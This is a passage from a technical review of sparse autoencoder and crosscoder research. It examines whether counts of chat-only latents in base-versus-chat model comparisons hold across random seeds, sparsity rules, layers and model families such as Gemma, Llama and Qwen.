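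Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary takes less computation, but several latents can then have the same partner. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use this method on decoder directions, also with a cut-off of 0.7. When they repeated the matching with the Hungarian algorithm, the two sets of matched latents were 98 percent the same. This suggests that the pairing method matters little, but requiring the encoder weights to agree as well can lower the share of latents that match. For this reason, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the share of latents with any close neighbour and the share that pass the stricter test.

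A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard, since two directions at that similarity share only about half of their squared length. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether such matches behave alike by correlating the activations of matched latents over the same text. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. So a match at 0.7 usually means the same latent, at least in those SAEs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends adding an output test that compares the effects of editing the two matched latents. On the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

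A crosscoder latent has a decoder vector for each model, so a researcher must also choose which one to compare across seeds. The chat vector is the sensible choice for chat-only latents, because the base vector is at most a fifth as long and may be mostly noise.

### How often latents recur in single-model autoencoders

The large studies of random seeds all use SAEs that are each trained on a single model. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward network inside Pythia 160M, a small open model. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They shared 42 percent of their latents. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent.

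Even after Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the latent would be active. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A chat-only latent that fails to recur may therefore still represent a real pattern that the second run missed.

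The shared fraction depends on the settings:

- **Width.** Wider dictionaries have less overlap. At the other extreme, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 latents five times, and on average 93 percent of the latents matched between two runs.
- **Number of active latents.** Raising k in a TopK SAE, which keeps the k strongest activations on each token, lowers the overlap.
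- **Layer.** Overlap is nearly constant across the middle layers of the model and lower in the early layers and the last one.
- **Training time.** Longer training raises the overlap.

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each latent is to reappear under a different seed, rather than comparing only two runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2 and chose one as the reference. The estimated probability for each of its latents is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match. They call a latent stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average was about 0.75. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

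They also applied the method to Gemma 2 2B:

| Layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65.3% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The layer 12 SAE has 65,536 latents, close to the crosscoders' 73,728, and the crosscoders read an adjacent layer. If chat-only latents behaved like the average latent in that SAE, about 65 of the 134 would recur in nearly every run, three would recur in almost none, and 66 would recur in some runs but not others. That is much more recurrence than the 30 percent for Llama suggests, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose used the output of a feedforward network and required the encoder weights to match, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream and compared only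 decoder directions.

The Gemma figures may also be too optimistic for the crosscoders, which had less training. An SAE trained on 1 billion tokens, the usual amount in that study, gets about 15,000 tokens for each of its 65,536 latents. The Gemma crosscoders processed about 400 million activation pairs, or roughly 5,400 per latent. Lim and colleagues tested the effect of training length on Pythia 70M, using dictionaries of 8,192 latents and three seeds. Among latents that recurred in both of the other runs or in neither, only 15 percent recurred in both after 50 million tokens (6,100 per latent), compared with 76 percent after 1 billion. Their model and dictionaries are much smaller, so tokens per latent is only a rough basis for comparison, but their result gives no reason to assume that the crosscoders had trained long enough for their latents to stabilize.

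Chat-only latents may be the last to become stable. In experiments on synthetic data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that every crosscoder design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. If latents become more stable with training, stopping early would leave the chat-only latents less stable than the rest of the dictionary. Longer training would help only up to a point. On GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens.

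### Reproducible errors under L1

The sparsity rule has a large effect on whether latents recur. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on layer 7 of GPT-2, always with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU, one of the rules in the table, gives each latent its own learned activation threshold.

| Sparsity rule | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
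| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The stable and unstable shares are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the study lists 44.7 percent stable and 8.0 percent unstable for what appear to be the same TopK settings. That difference is small compared with the gap between L1 and the two TopK rules. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds with an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at similar sparsity.

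About two thirds of the chat-only latents found with an L1 penalty on Gemma failed the test for being new, though L1 dictionaries are more repeatable. BatchTopK removes most of these false latents, but it belongs to the family of sparsity rules whose dictionaries vary most between seeds.

The two findings are compatible. Complete Shrinkage takes a fixed amount off a weak base direction whatever the starting weights were, so the same false chat-only latents should recur across runs. A researcher who trained ten L1 crosscoders and kept only the chat-only latents present in all of them could still end up with a mostly false list.

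Latent Decoupling may make an L1 crosscoder less stable across seeds than a single-model SAE trained with L1. The L1 loss is equal for one shared latent and for a decoupled pair (one chat-only, one base-only), so the starting weights may decide which the crosscoder learns. A single-model SAE doesn't have these two equivalent solutions. BatchTopK favours the single shared latent, which should make the outcome depend less on the seed. Both predictions follow from the loss functions, and no published experiment appears to have tested them.

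The number of active latents creates a similar conflict. Research on SAEs with too few active latents suggested that an L0 near 200 may suit Gemma better than the 100 used for the crosscoders. But raising k from 32 to 80 in the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 lowered the stable share from 61.9 to 49.9 percent. Lim and colleagues found that 64 percent of latents recurred in all three runs at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128 and only 3 percent at k = 256. Many latents were dead or nearly so at k = 256, but only about 16 percent of the others recurred. Activation vectors in that model have 512 entries, so 256 active latents is an extreme setting. An L0 of 200 would be less extreme for Gemma, whose vectors have 2,304 entries.

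### What unstable latents contribute

If a chat-only latent depends on the seed, it matters whether removing what it represents would change the chat model's behavior. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the effect of removing latents in GPT-2 by setting groups of them to zero. Stable latents are active more often, so they compared each group of stable latents with a group of unstable latents four times as large. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones damaged it much more. The results were similar when they fed the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

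Many unstable latents detected pieces of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often detected phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings. The researchers had a language model describe each latent from the text on which it was active. The descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones, and contained the word "phrase" for 4 percent of unstable latents and 32 percent of stable ones.

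This suggests that the chat-only latents most likely to vanish in a second run are also the least important. However, these tests measure average effects over ordinary text. A latent for an unusual kind of harmful request might be active on very few tokens and hardly affect the average prediction, yet still strongly affect how the chat model handles that request.

A latent can have a clear description without being stable across seeds. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which had learned nothing, still produced some latents whose descriptions scored highly, but few of these latents recurred across seeds. A clear description of a chat-only latent is therefore weaker evidence than finding the latent again in another run.

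### Reproducible subspaces

Unstable latents may still describe something that recurs across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable latents occupy a smaller part of activation space than those of stable latents. The effective rank of the unstable directions, roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread, was 59 to 65 percent of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for an equally large set of stable ones. The subspace that best fitted the unstable latents of one run also closely fitted those of other runs, although the individual latents did not match.

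An experiment with artificial data showed how this can happen. The researchers used 100 known features to generate activations with 32 entries each. Eighty of the features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in the same plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in other runs only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently.

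Suppose chat tuning added a two-dimensional plane of refusals, varying in firmness and tone. Latent activations cannot be negative, so a crosscoder needs at least three directions to reach every point in this plane. One run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions in the two runs are then 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match. Each run finds three chat-only latents, with none in common, although both sets represent the same plane. A third run might use four directions, which would raise the count to four.

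For a plane like this, the number of dimensions that chat tuning added would be a more stable measure than the number of latents. A researcher could check this in crosscoders by measuring how much of one run's chat-only directions lies in the subspace spanned by the other run's. The 134 directions in the BatchTopK crosscoder span at most 134 of 2,304 dimensions, so an unrelated direction would have only about 6 percent of its squared length in their subspace. A much higher figure would be strong evidence that the two runs had found the same thing. The L1 crosscoder would need a modified test, because its 3,176 chat-only directions could span the entire space.

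Gerasimov and colleagues note that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way. Some may represent rare patterns that one run had room for and another did not.

### Activation frequency and exclusive latents

In the GPT-2 experiments, stable latents were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. Exclusive latents in a crosscoder tend to be active more often than shared ones, so they might also be more stable than average. This is only an inference from single-model SAEs, and there are reasons to doubt it.

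Even in SAEs, how often a latent is active is a weak predictor of whether it will recur in another run. Paulo and Belrose found many orphans that were active more often than the latents shared by all nine runs. Lim and colleagues scored how well properties of a latent in a single run predicted its recurrence, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Frequency alone scored 0.61. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Six properties together scored 0.87.

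If a chat-only latent is active often because it covers several unrelated contexts, it could be hard to find again with another seed, since the starting weights may determine which contexts are grouped together. Many chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are also tied to template tokens, and latents that respond to punctuation and formatting are common among the unstable ones in GPT-2.

Another seed would most likely find some of the same chat-only latents but not all of them. A latent for a broad, frequent behaviour such as refusing a request should recur in some form, while narrow or mixed latents should appear in some runs and not others. Neighbour crowding takes little compute to measure in a finished dictionary, so researchers could check the public Gemma crosscoders for it without training anything new. They would still need several crosscoder runs to learn whether it predicts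 stability there as well.

### Crosscoders trained with several seeds

Older work on SAEs made the choice of seed seem less of a concern because much of it compared overall scores. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 with two seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the text samples. At several layers and sparsity levels, the two runs had nearly the same L0 and damaged GPT-2's predictions by nearly the same amount.

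The same study shows why such scores cannot identify which latents a run has found. Its ordinary SAEs, trained with an L1 penalty, learned similar features with both seeds. But the SAEs it trained to preserve the model's final output, without having to reconstruct its activations, learned quite different features with each seed even though their scores agreed. Similarly, a crosscoder could explain 87 percent of the variance in every run while its list of chat-only latents changed.

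Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2025) used three seeds to train crosscoders with 16,384 latents that compare checkpoints of the same model during pretraining. Putting the crosscoders' reconstructions into the models usually raised the prediction loss by less than 0.2. The losses are averaged over the seeds, so they show that training is reliable but not whether the three runs agree on which latents belong to one checkpoint.

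Jiralerspong and Bricken come closer to testing individual latents. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, two chat models from different companies, using the design that reserves a fixed share of the dictionary for each model. They trained the version with a 5 percent share three times. A broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared among Qwen's exclusive latents in all three runs. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in two of the three, as did narrower latents for Chinese positions on subjects such as Taiwan. The researchers had set the number of reserved latents, so the count was the same in each run even though some of the latents differed. They checked only a few latents, selected for their effect on behaviour, and these may be more stable than the other exclusive latents.

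No published study appears to have trained crosscoders on a base model and its chat version with several random seeds and matched the chat-only latents across runs, although informal replications may exist. The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues released cannot serve as a second run for Gemma, because it differs from the later ones in much more than its seed.

Running three seeds for each of the two sparsity rules would take about sixty hours on one GPU at the speed Minder and colleagues report. For each pair of runs, a researcher could record the two counts, the share of chat-only latents with a match anywhere in the other dictionary, and the share whose match is also chat-only. Comparing the counts would show how much of the difference between 134 and 3,176 is noise, which is probably very little. The two shares would show how many of the 134 latents are worth describing individually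 and supply the missing baseline for matching dictionaries of different widths.

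## Do the counts hold at other layers and in other model families?

The best-known counts of chat-only latents all come from the middle of a model. Lindsey and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B use layer 13 of 26. The count could vary much more across layers or model pairs than across random seeds, because a different layer or model pair changes the activations themselves, while a new seed affects only the dictionary that training finds in them.

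### The choice of layer 13

Minder and colleagues chose layer 13 because they expected the richest representations there. They list their focus on the middle layers of small models as a limitation. They expect their findings about the loss functions to hold at other layers, but they make no definitive claims about whether the latents there would be as interpretable or affect the model as much.

A count from a crosscoder that reads only layer 13 also can't include the effects of any changes that chat tuning makes to later layers. Counting from zero, layer 13 is the fourteenth of 26 layers, and its output doesn't depend on the weights of the last twelve.

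An informal experiment by Dumas and colleagues suggests that changes in later layers matter. They replaced the layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B with layers from the chat version, step by step. With half of the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions but kept the base model's directness. When asked who had trained it, the model named ChatGPT and OpenAI in the early stages, and identified itself correctly as Gemma, trained by Google, only after layers 20 to 25 were replaced. The researchers suggest that the chat model's earlier layers represent being a chatbot, and that the base model's later layers turn this into "ChatGPT" because of their training data. If so, a crosscoder at layer 13 could find a latent for being a chatbot, but a latent for being Gemma would more likely appear several layers later.

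### Reasons to expect a different count in later layers

Minder and colleagues cite five studies from 2020 to 2023 as evidence that fine-tuning often changes a model's upper layers most and leaves its lower layers largely intact. This would suggest that layers above 13 have more chat-only latents than layer 13 does.

A large change in a layer's activations does not necessarily produce many new latents. Fine-tuning might double the strength of 500 existing concepts, each of which would score 0.75 and not be counted as chat-only. At least two of the five studies measured how similar a layer's activations were overall before and after fine-tuning, which does not distinguish new concepts from stronger old ones.

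A count at one layer also leaves out concepts that have already faded or have not yet formed. Most latents in the 18-layer model that Lindsey and colleagues studied peaked at a particular layer. If chat tuning added ten new concepts at each of Gemma's 26 layers, and each lasted for five layers, it would add 260 concepts in total, but a crosscoder at a middle layer would find only 50 of them. Adding up the counts from all 26 layers would give 1,200, because it would count most concepts five times. Getting a total for the whole model would therefore require matching concepts across layers.

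### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

Training a crosscoder at every layer takes a lot of compute. Researchers can use less by testing how well an SAE trained on the base model reconstructs the chat model's activations. If it does nearly as well as an SAE trained on the chat model, the base model's latents can express most of what the chat model represents at that layer.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large public set of SAEs for Gemma 2, tested base-model SAEs on the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers generated 1,024 responses with the chat version and reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on each version. The base-model SAEs increased the prediction loss only slightly more than the chat-model SAEs did. The researchers speculate that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have less effect on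 next-token prediction. If so, the base-model SAEs would reconstruct the activations less well than their small effect on predictions suggests.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) makes the comparison in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words across a passage instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained one SAE on the base version and one on the instruction-tuned version with identical settings. They inserted each into the tuned model at several layers and sparsity levels, and measured the variance explained and the increase in loss. The two SAEs performed almost identically at every layer except the deepest, layer 27, where their losses differed. This fits the older findings about upper layers, though Dream generates text differently from Gemma and Llama.

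Neither test can replace a count, because a "nearly identical" result at a middle layer is compatible with very different numbers of new latents. In the wider Gemma crosscoders, about 100 latents are active on each token, and the average latent is active on one token in 740. At that rate, 134 chat-only latents would account for about 0.2 of the active latents on a token, and 3,176 would account for about 4. The real figures are probably higher, since exclusive latents tend to be active more often than average. Still, a base SAE that lacked all 134 could reconstruct the average token almost as well as one that had them.

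Dumas and colleagues tried to get chat-specific latents from a base SAE more directly. They computed its latent activations on the chat model and applied Latent Scaling, but the latents that the test marked as chat-specific were not interpretable. They list possible reasons, including interference from template tokens, too little capacity or training in their SAE, and too large a difference between the two models. Too large a difference would be a particular problem in the deepest layers, where tuning seems to change the model most.

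### Dictionaries at several layers

Other studies use dictionaries at several depths without producing a chat-only count. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection of SAEs, to examine Gemma 3 1B at layers 7, 13 and 22, with three dictionary widths at each layer. The researchers fine-tune the instruction-tuned model separately on four tasks and look for latents that each task disrupted. They keep the SAEs fixed, so a change in a latent's activation must come from the language model, not from the random seed of a second dictionary. But a fixed dictionary has no latent for a concept that fine-tuning created, so this design can count altered latents but not new ones.

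*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) instead trains new SAEs on both pretrained and fine-tuned BERT, an older text-analysis model, at layers 3, 6 and 12. These SAEs can represent new concepts, but each has only 1,024 latents for 768-dimensional activation vectors, which leaves few latents for rare concepts. Two SAEs trained on the same model can share well under half of their latents, so a latent may lack a match in the pretrained model's SAE only because the two SAEs were trained separately.

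A crosscoder that spans layers would avoid the need to match separate dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, so each latent had 30 decoder norms. They found four patterns of norms that many latents shared. One covered the early layers of all three models, one the later layers of all three, one the middle layers of the smallest model, and one the middle layers of the two larger models. They tentatively concluded that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers as models grow. The same design would work for a base and chat model, with a norm for each combination of layer and model.

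No published study appears to count chat-only latents at several layers of the same base and chat model. Based on the times Minder and colleagues report for Gemma 2 2B, six layers would take about 60 GPU hours of training and another 36 to fit the Latent Scaling factors, plus the time to collect the activations. The share of latents that recur across seeds differs from layer to layer, so each layer would ideally need more than one run.

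### Counts for five pairs of models

The evidence on other model families is better. Minder and colleagues trained L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on four more pairs of models. Two pairs are the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The other two compare an already tuned model with a version fine-tuned for a narrower purpose. One is the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and Meditron3, a medical model built from it. The other is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained for reasoning and a version that Nvidia trained further with reinforcement learning. For these two pairs, the count covers latents found only in the further-tuned model.

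| Pair | L1 | False under L1 | BatchTopK | False under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B and reinforcement-learning version | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

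All the counts use the same cut-off of 0.9 on the relative norm difference, and a latent is false if its Latent Scaling ratio is above 0.6. The L1 count is 24 times the BatchTopK count for Gemma, 25 times for Llama 3.1 8B and 108 times for Llama 3.2 1B. The last factor depends on only 17 BatchTopK latents, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot. Still, the gap is large in every chat pair, so it is very unlikely to be specific to Gemma.

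The false rates under BatchTopK are less certain than those under L1. In the Llama 3.2 1B crosscoder, two of 17 latents are false, so one more or one fewer false latent would change the rate by about six percentage points. The paper lists a false rate of 0.0 percent for the two narrow fine-tunes, but neither had any latents above the cut-off that could be false.

The L1 crosscoders also have more false latents for the chat pairs (1,071 to 2,132) than for the narrow ones (235 and 58). Complete Shrinkage would produce this pattern, because it only affects concepts that are weaker in one model than in the other, and heavier tuning should create more of them. Since the number of false latents varies between pairs, researchers cannot measure it on a pair that barely differs and subtract it from the count for a chat model.

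### Training differences between the pairs

The Gemma and Llama crosscoders differ in more than their language models:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 of the L1 crosscoder | about 100 | 201 | 110 |
| L1 penalty weight | 0.04, then 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| k for BatchTopK | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Starting decoder norm, BatchTopK | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Variance explained, L1 | about 84% | 76.6% | 76.5% |
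| Variance explained, BatchTopK | 87.6% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Chat template | Gemma's own | partly replaced | partly replaced |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also lowered k gradually from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps to prevent dead latents. To save compute, they fitted its Latent Scaling factors on 10 million tokens instead of 50 million. A latent active on one token in a million would have about 10 active tokens in this sample instead of 50, so the ratios of rare latents are noisier for this model.

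The template may matter more. In the Llama runs, two line breaks replaced the token that opens a turn's header, and four hash signs replaced the tokens that close the header and the turn. Without the 40 percent of Gemma's BatchTopK chat-only latents that are active mainly on template tokens, its count would fall from 134 to about 80, below the 97 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama chat models may also behave less typically in a format that wasn't used to tune them, which would tend to hide some of what tuning added.

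Dictionary width may also differ. Minder and colleagues used the Gemma training pipeline for Llama 3.2 1B. If they kept the expansion factor of 32, the dictionary had 65,536 latents, because the model's activation vectors have 2,048 entries. The same factor would give 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries. Under L1, the chat-only share would then be 4.3 percent for Gemma, 2.8 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and 1.9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger Llama has more chat-only latents than the smaller one, but they may make up a smaller share of its dictionary.

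Some of the differences in false rates fit what we would expect from the loss functions. Allowing more active latents should reduce shrinkage under L1, and the Llama 3.1 8B crosscoder, with an L0 of 201, has the lowest false rate of the five L1 crosscoders. Under BatchTopK, a larger k should leave more room for decoupled pairs, and the Llama 3.1 8B crosscoder has the highest false rate. But Llama 3.2 1B has a similar rate with k = 100, so something else about the Llama setup could explain the high rates.

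### Comparisons that the counts support

Comparing L1 with BatchTopK within one pair is fairly safe because both crosscoders are trained on activations from the same language models and have nearly the same L0. The largest mismatch is in Llama 3.2 1B, with 110 active latents under L1 and 100 under BatchTopK, which Minder and colleagues note puts BatchTopK at a slight disadvantage. Some doubt remains because each crosscoder was trained only once.

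Comparing different pairs is harder, because the ranking depends on how one counts:

| Way of counting | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Medical Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, false latents removed | 1,044 | 1,232 | 773 | 11 | 1 |
| BatchTopK, false latents removed | 133 | 84 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| L1, ratio below 0.2 | 13 | 234 | 24 | 7 | 0 |
| BatchTopK, ratio below 0.2 | 301 | 382 | 137 | 13 | 0 |

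By relative norm difference, Gemma has more chat-only latents than Llama 3.1 8B under both L1 and BatchTopK. Once the false latents are removed, Llama 3.1 8B has more under L1, but Gemma still has more under BatchTopK. Llama 3.1 8B also has more latents with a ratio below 0.2 under both rules. The BatchTopK counts by ratio probably cover more of the dictionary than the L1 counts do, so they are best compared with each other and not with the L1 counts. These figures give no basis for saying that chat tuning added more to one model than to the other.

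Llama 3.1 8B has more new latents than Llama 3.2 1B by every counting method. However, the larger model's crosscoders also had twice the L0 and probably twice the width, so this comparison can't show whether larger models gain more features from chat tuning. Training a crosscoder on Llama 3.2 1B with k = 200 and 131,072 latents could separate the effect of model size from the effect of these settings.

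The gap between the chat pairs and the narrow fine-tunes is more trustworthy. All three chat pairs have more new latents than both narrow pairs by every measure, usually many times more. Gemma 2 2B gives the cleanest comparison, since its chat and medical comparisons use the same architecture with an L0 of about 100. The L1 count is 3,176 for chat tuning and 246 for medical tuning, or 1,044 and 11 without the false latents. The training text differed, with 89 million tokens for the medical comparison and about 200 million, used twice, for the chat comparison. These differences could change a count by a factor of a few, but probably not by a factor of 90.

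### Zero counts for narrow fine-tuning

The BatchTopK crosscoders found no exclusive latents for the medical and reasoning models. Fine-tuning may have only adjusted existing concepts in these models, or the crosscoders may have missed the new ones.

*Delta-Crosscoder* gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. It tests several methods on ten models with known changes from narrow fine-tuning. A method succeeds on a model if it finds a latent whose strongest activations and steering effects match the trained behaviour. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on five of the ten models with k = 200 and on four with k = 400. Designating some latents as shared raised the number to six, and the study's own method succeeded on all ten. The ordinary crosscoder therefore missed real changes in at least five models. The Gemma and Qwen crosscoders had an L0 of about 100, which the study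 does not test, so its success rates may not apply to them directly.

The two narrow pairs differ in how many latents have low ratios. In the medical comparison, the BatchTopK crosscoder has 13 latents with a ratio below 0.2 and 55 below 0.4, so some of its latents belong mostly to the medical model. They don't count as fine-tuned-only because the starting model's direction is more than a fifth as long as the medical model's. In the reasoning comparison, the crosscoder has none below 0.2 and two below 0.4. Further reinforcement learning on a model already trained to reason may have created hardly any new concepts, but it would take a study in the style of *Delta-Crosscoder* to say so with confidence.

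### Newer model families

No published study appears to count chat-only latents for a base model and its chat version in newer families such as Gemma 3 or Qwen3. Crosscoder research in 2026 has mostly made other comparisons. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained for reasoning. They used 100 million pairs of matching tokens from the middle layers of each pair of models. All four models were tuned after pretraining. A latent exclusive to one model could come from its pretraining data, its architecture or its tuning, so even an unrestricted count would not isolate what tuning added.

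*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* reports counts for two five-layer models, one mixture-of-experts and one dense, that the researchers trained from scratch on the same billion tokens. At the third layer, the crosscoder found 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. The paper's cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 are much looser than the Gemma ones, so an exclusive latent's weaker direction can be up to 60 percent as long as its stronger one. Both exclusive counts would be smaller with the Gemma cut-offs.

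The scores in that study also lacked the three clear clusters seen when a crosscoder compares a model with its fine-tuned version. An ordinary crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder directions were almost unrelated. Merging two different concepts into one latent in this way is the reverse of Latent Decoupling, and it hides differences between the models. The effect may be weaker for a chat model, because it starts from its base model's weights. But if heavier tuning moves newer chat models further from their base models, crosscoders could hide more of the difference, and a smaller count of new features would not mean that less had changed.

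### Another BatchTopK run on Gemma 2 2B

The count can vary widely even on the same model pair. In *Cross-Model Crosscoder*, caiovicentino1, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the original Gemma pair with the same layer, width and k as Minder and colleagues. It had 3 chat-only latents, compared with 134 in theirs.

The two crosscoders reconstruct the activations about equally well. The new one explains 87.7 percent of the variance for the base model and 86.7 percent for the chat model, within half a percentage point of the earlier one. But 43 percent of its latents are dead, leaving about 42,100 in use. It was also trained on 100 million tokens, about a quarter as many activation pairs as the earlier crosscoder. The smaller amount of training data could matter because crosscoders tend to learn exclusive concepts later than shared ones, as Jiralerspong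 and Bricken found with synthetic data.

The new run also normalised each model's activations separately, which removes the effect of the chat model's larger activations. If the chat model's activations were 1.25 times as long as the base model's, a latent would now need a score of about 0.92 on the old scale to pass the 0.9 cut-off. Only about 40 of the 134 latents score that high, judging by the ranks that Minder and colleagues list. Normalisation could therefore explain much of the drop, but it should also have raised the base-only count, which fell from 5 to 4.

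This is weak evidence, because the only account of the run is one person's short model card, which gives no cut-offs for the classes. But it is the closest thing to a second BatchTopK run on this pair, and its count is about 45 times smaller. If a careful replication confirmed the result, the counts from two runs on Gemma would differ by more than Gemma's 134 differs from Llama 3.2 1B's 17.

### The balance between chat-only and base-only latents

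Some studies also compare how many latents belong only to the chat model and how many only to the base model. It is tempting to read this as what tuning added against what it removed. The ratio varies widely:

| Crosscoder | Chat-only | Base-only | Chat-only per base-only latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1 million latents | 4,000 to 5,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 | about 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, L1, 16,384 latents | 265 | 98 | 2.7 |
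| Gemma 2 2B, L1, 73,728 latents | 3,176 | 1,437 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK, 73,728 latents | 134 | 5 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK, normalised | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same near-equal split in smaller Claude models. They considered whether too many chat transcripts in the training text had caused chatbot latents to appear on both sides. Leaving the transcripts out removed about a fifth of the exclusive latents but did not make the split less equal.

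The interpretable exclusive latents on the two sides were active in similar contexts, such as conversations with a chatbot, which further supports the idea that tuning alters old concepts instead of replacing them. If tuning changes when a concept is active, the crosscoder may store it as one latent on each side and so add one to both counts, as happened in the synthetic data with shifted activation patterns.

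Suppose tuning alters 4,000 concepts, adds 500 and removes 100. A crosscoder that splits every altered concept into a chat-only and a base-only latent would have 4,500 chat-only and 4,100 base-only latents, a ratio of 1.1. One that stores the altered concepts as shared latents would have 500 and 100, a ratio of 5. BatchTopK discourages splitting, so it should give a less balanced count. On Gemma, switching from L1 to BatchTopK cut the chat-only count by a factor of 24 and the base-only count by a factor of 287. However, only 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents in the L1 crosscoder pointed in nearly the same direction. For splitting to explain the drops, most altered concepts would have to have changed direction or be spread over several latents.

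Shrinkage can also skew the counts towards the chat model in Gemma, where the base side of a latent is usually weaker. The Claude models may not differ in scale like this, or Anthropic may have normalised the difference away. Either would fit with what Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect, which is that the balance in their counts comes from their models or training setup, though they do not single out scale.

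The chat template does not explain the L1 imbalance, because the narrower Gemma crosscoder was trained without the template and still has the higher ratio of the two. Under BatchTopK, removing the template latents would lower the ratio only from 27 to about 16.

A base-only latent may also represent a concept that the chat model still has. If tuning made a concept active on every token, the constant offset in the chat decoder could represent it without any active latent. The latent that represented the concept on some tokens in the base model would then need no chat direction, so it would look base-only.

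Minder and colleagues left the base-only latents largely unexplored, so nobody knows how many of the 1,437 in the L1 crosscoder are false. Latent Scaling would also work on these latents, by fitting each one's base direction to both models' activations. If most of them failed, we could infer little about tuning from the 2.2 ratio of chat-only to base-only latents, since about two thirds of the chat-only latents are false as well.

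## Do the counted latents account for the change in behaviour?

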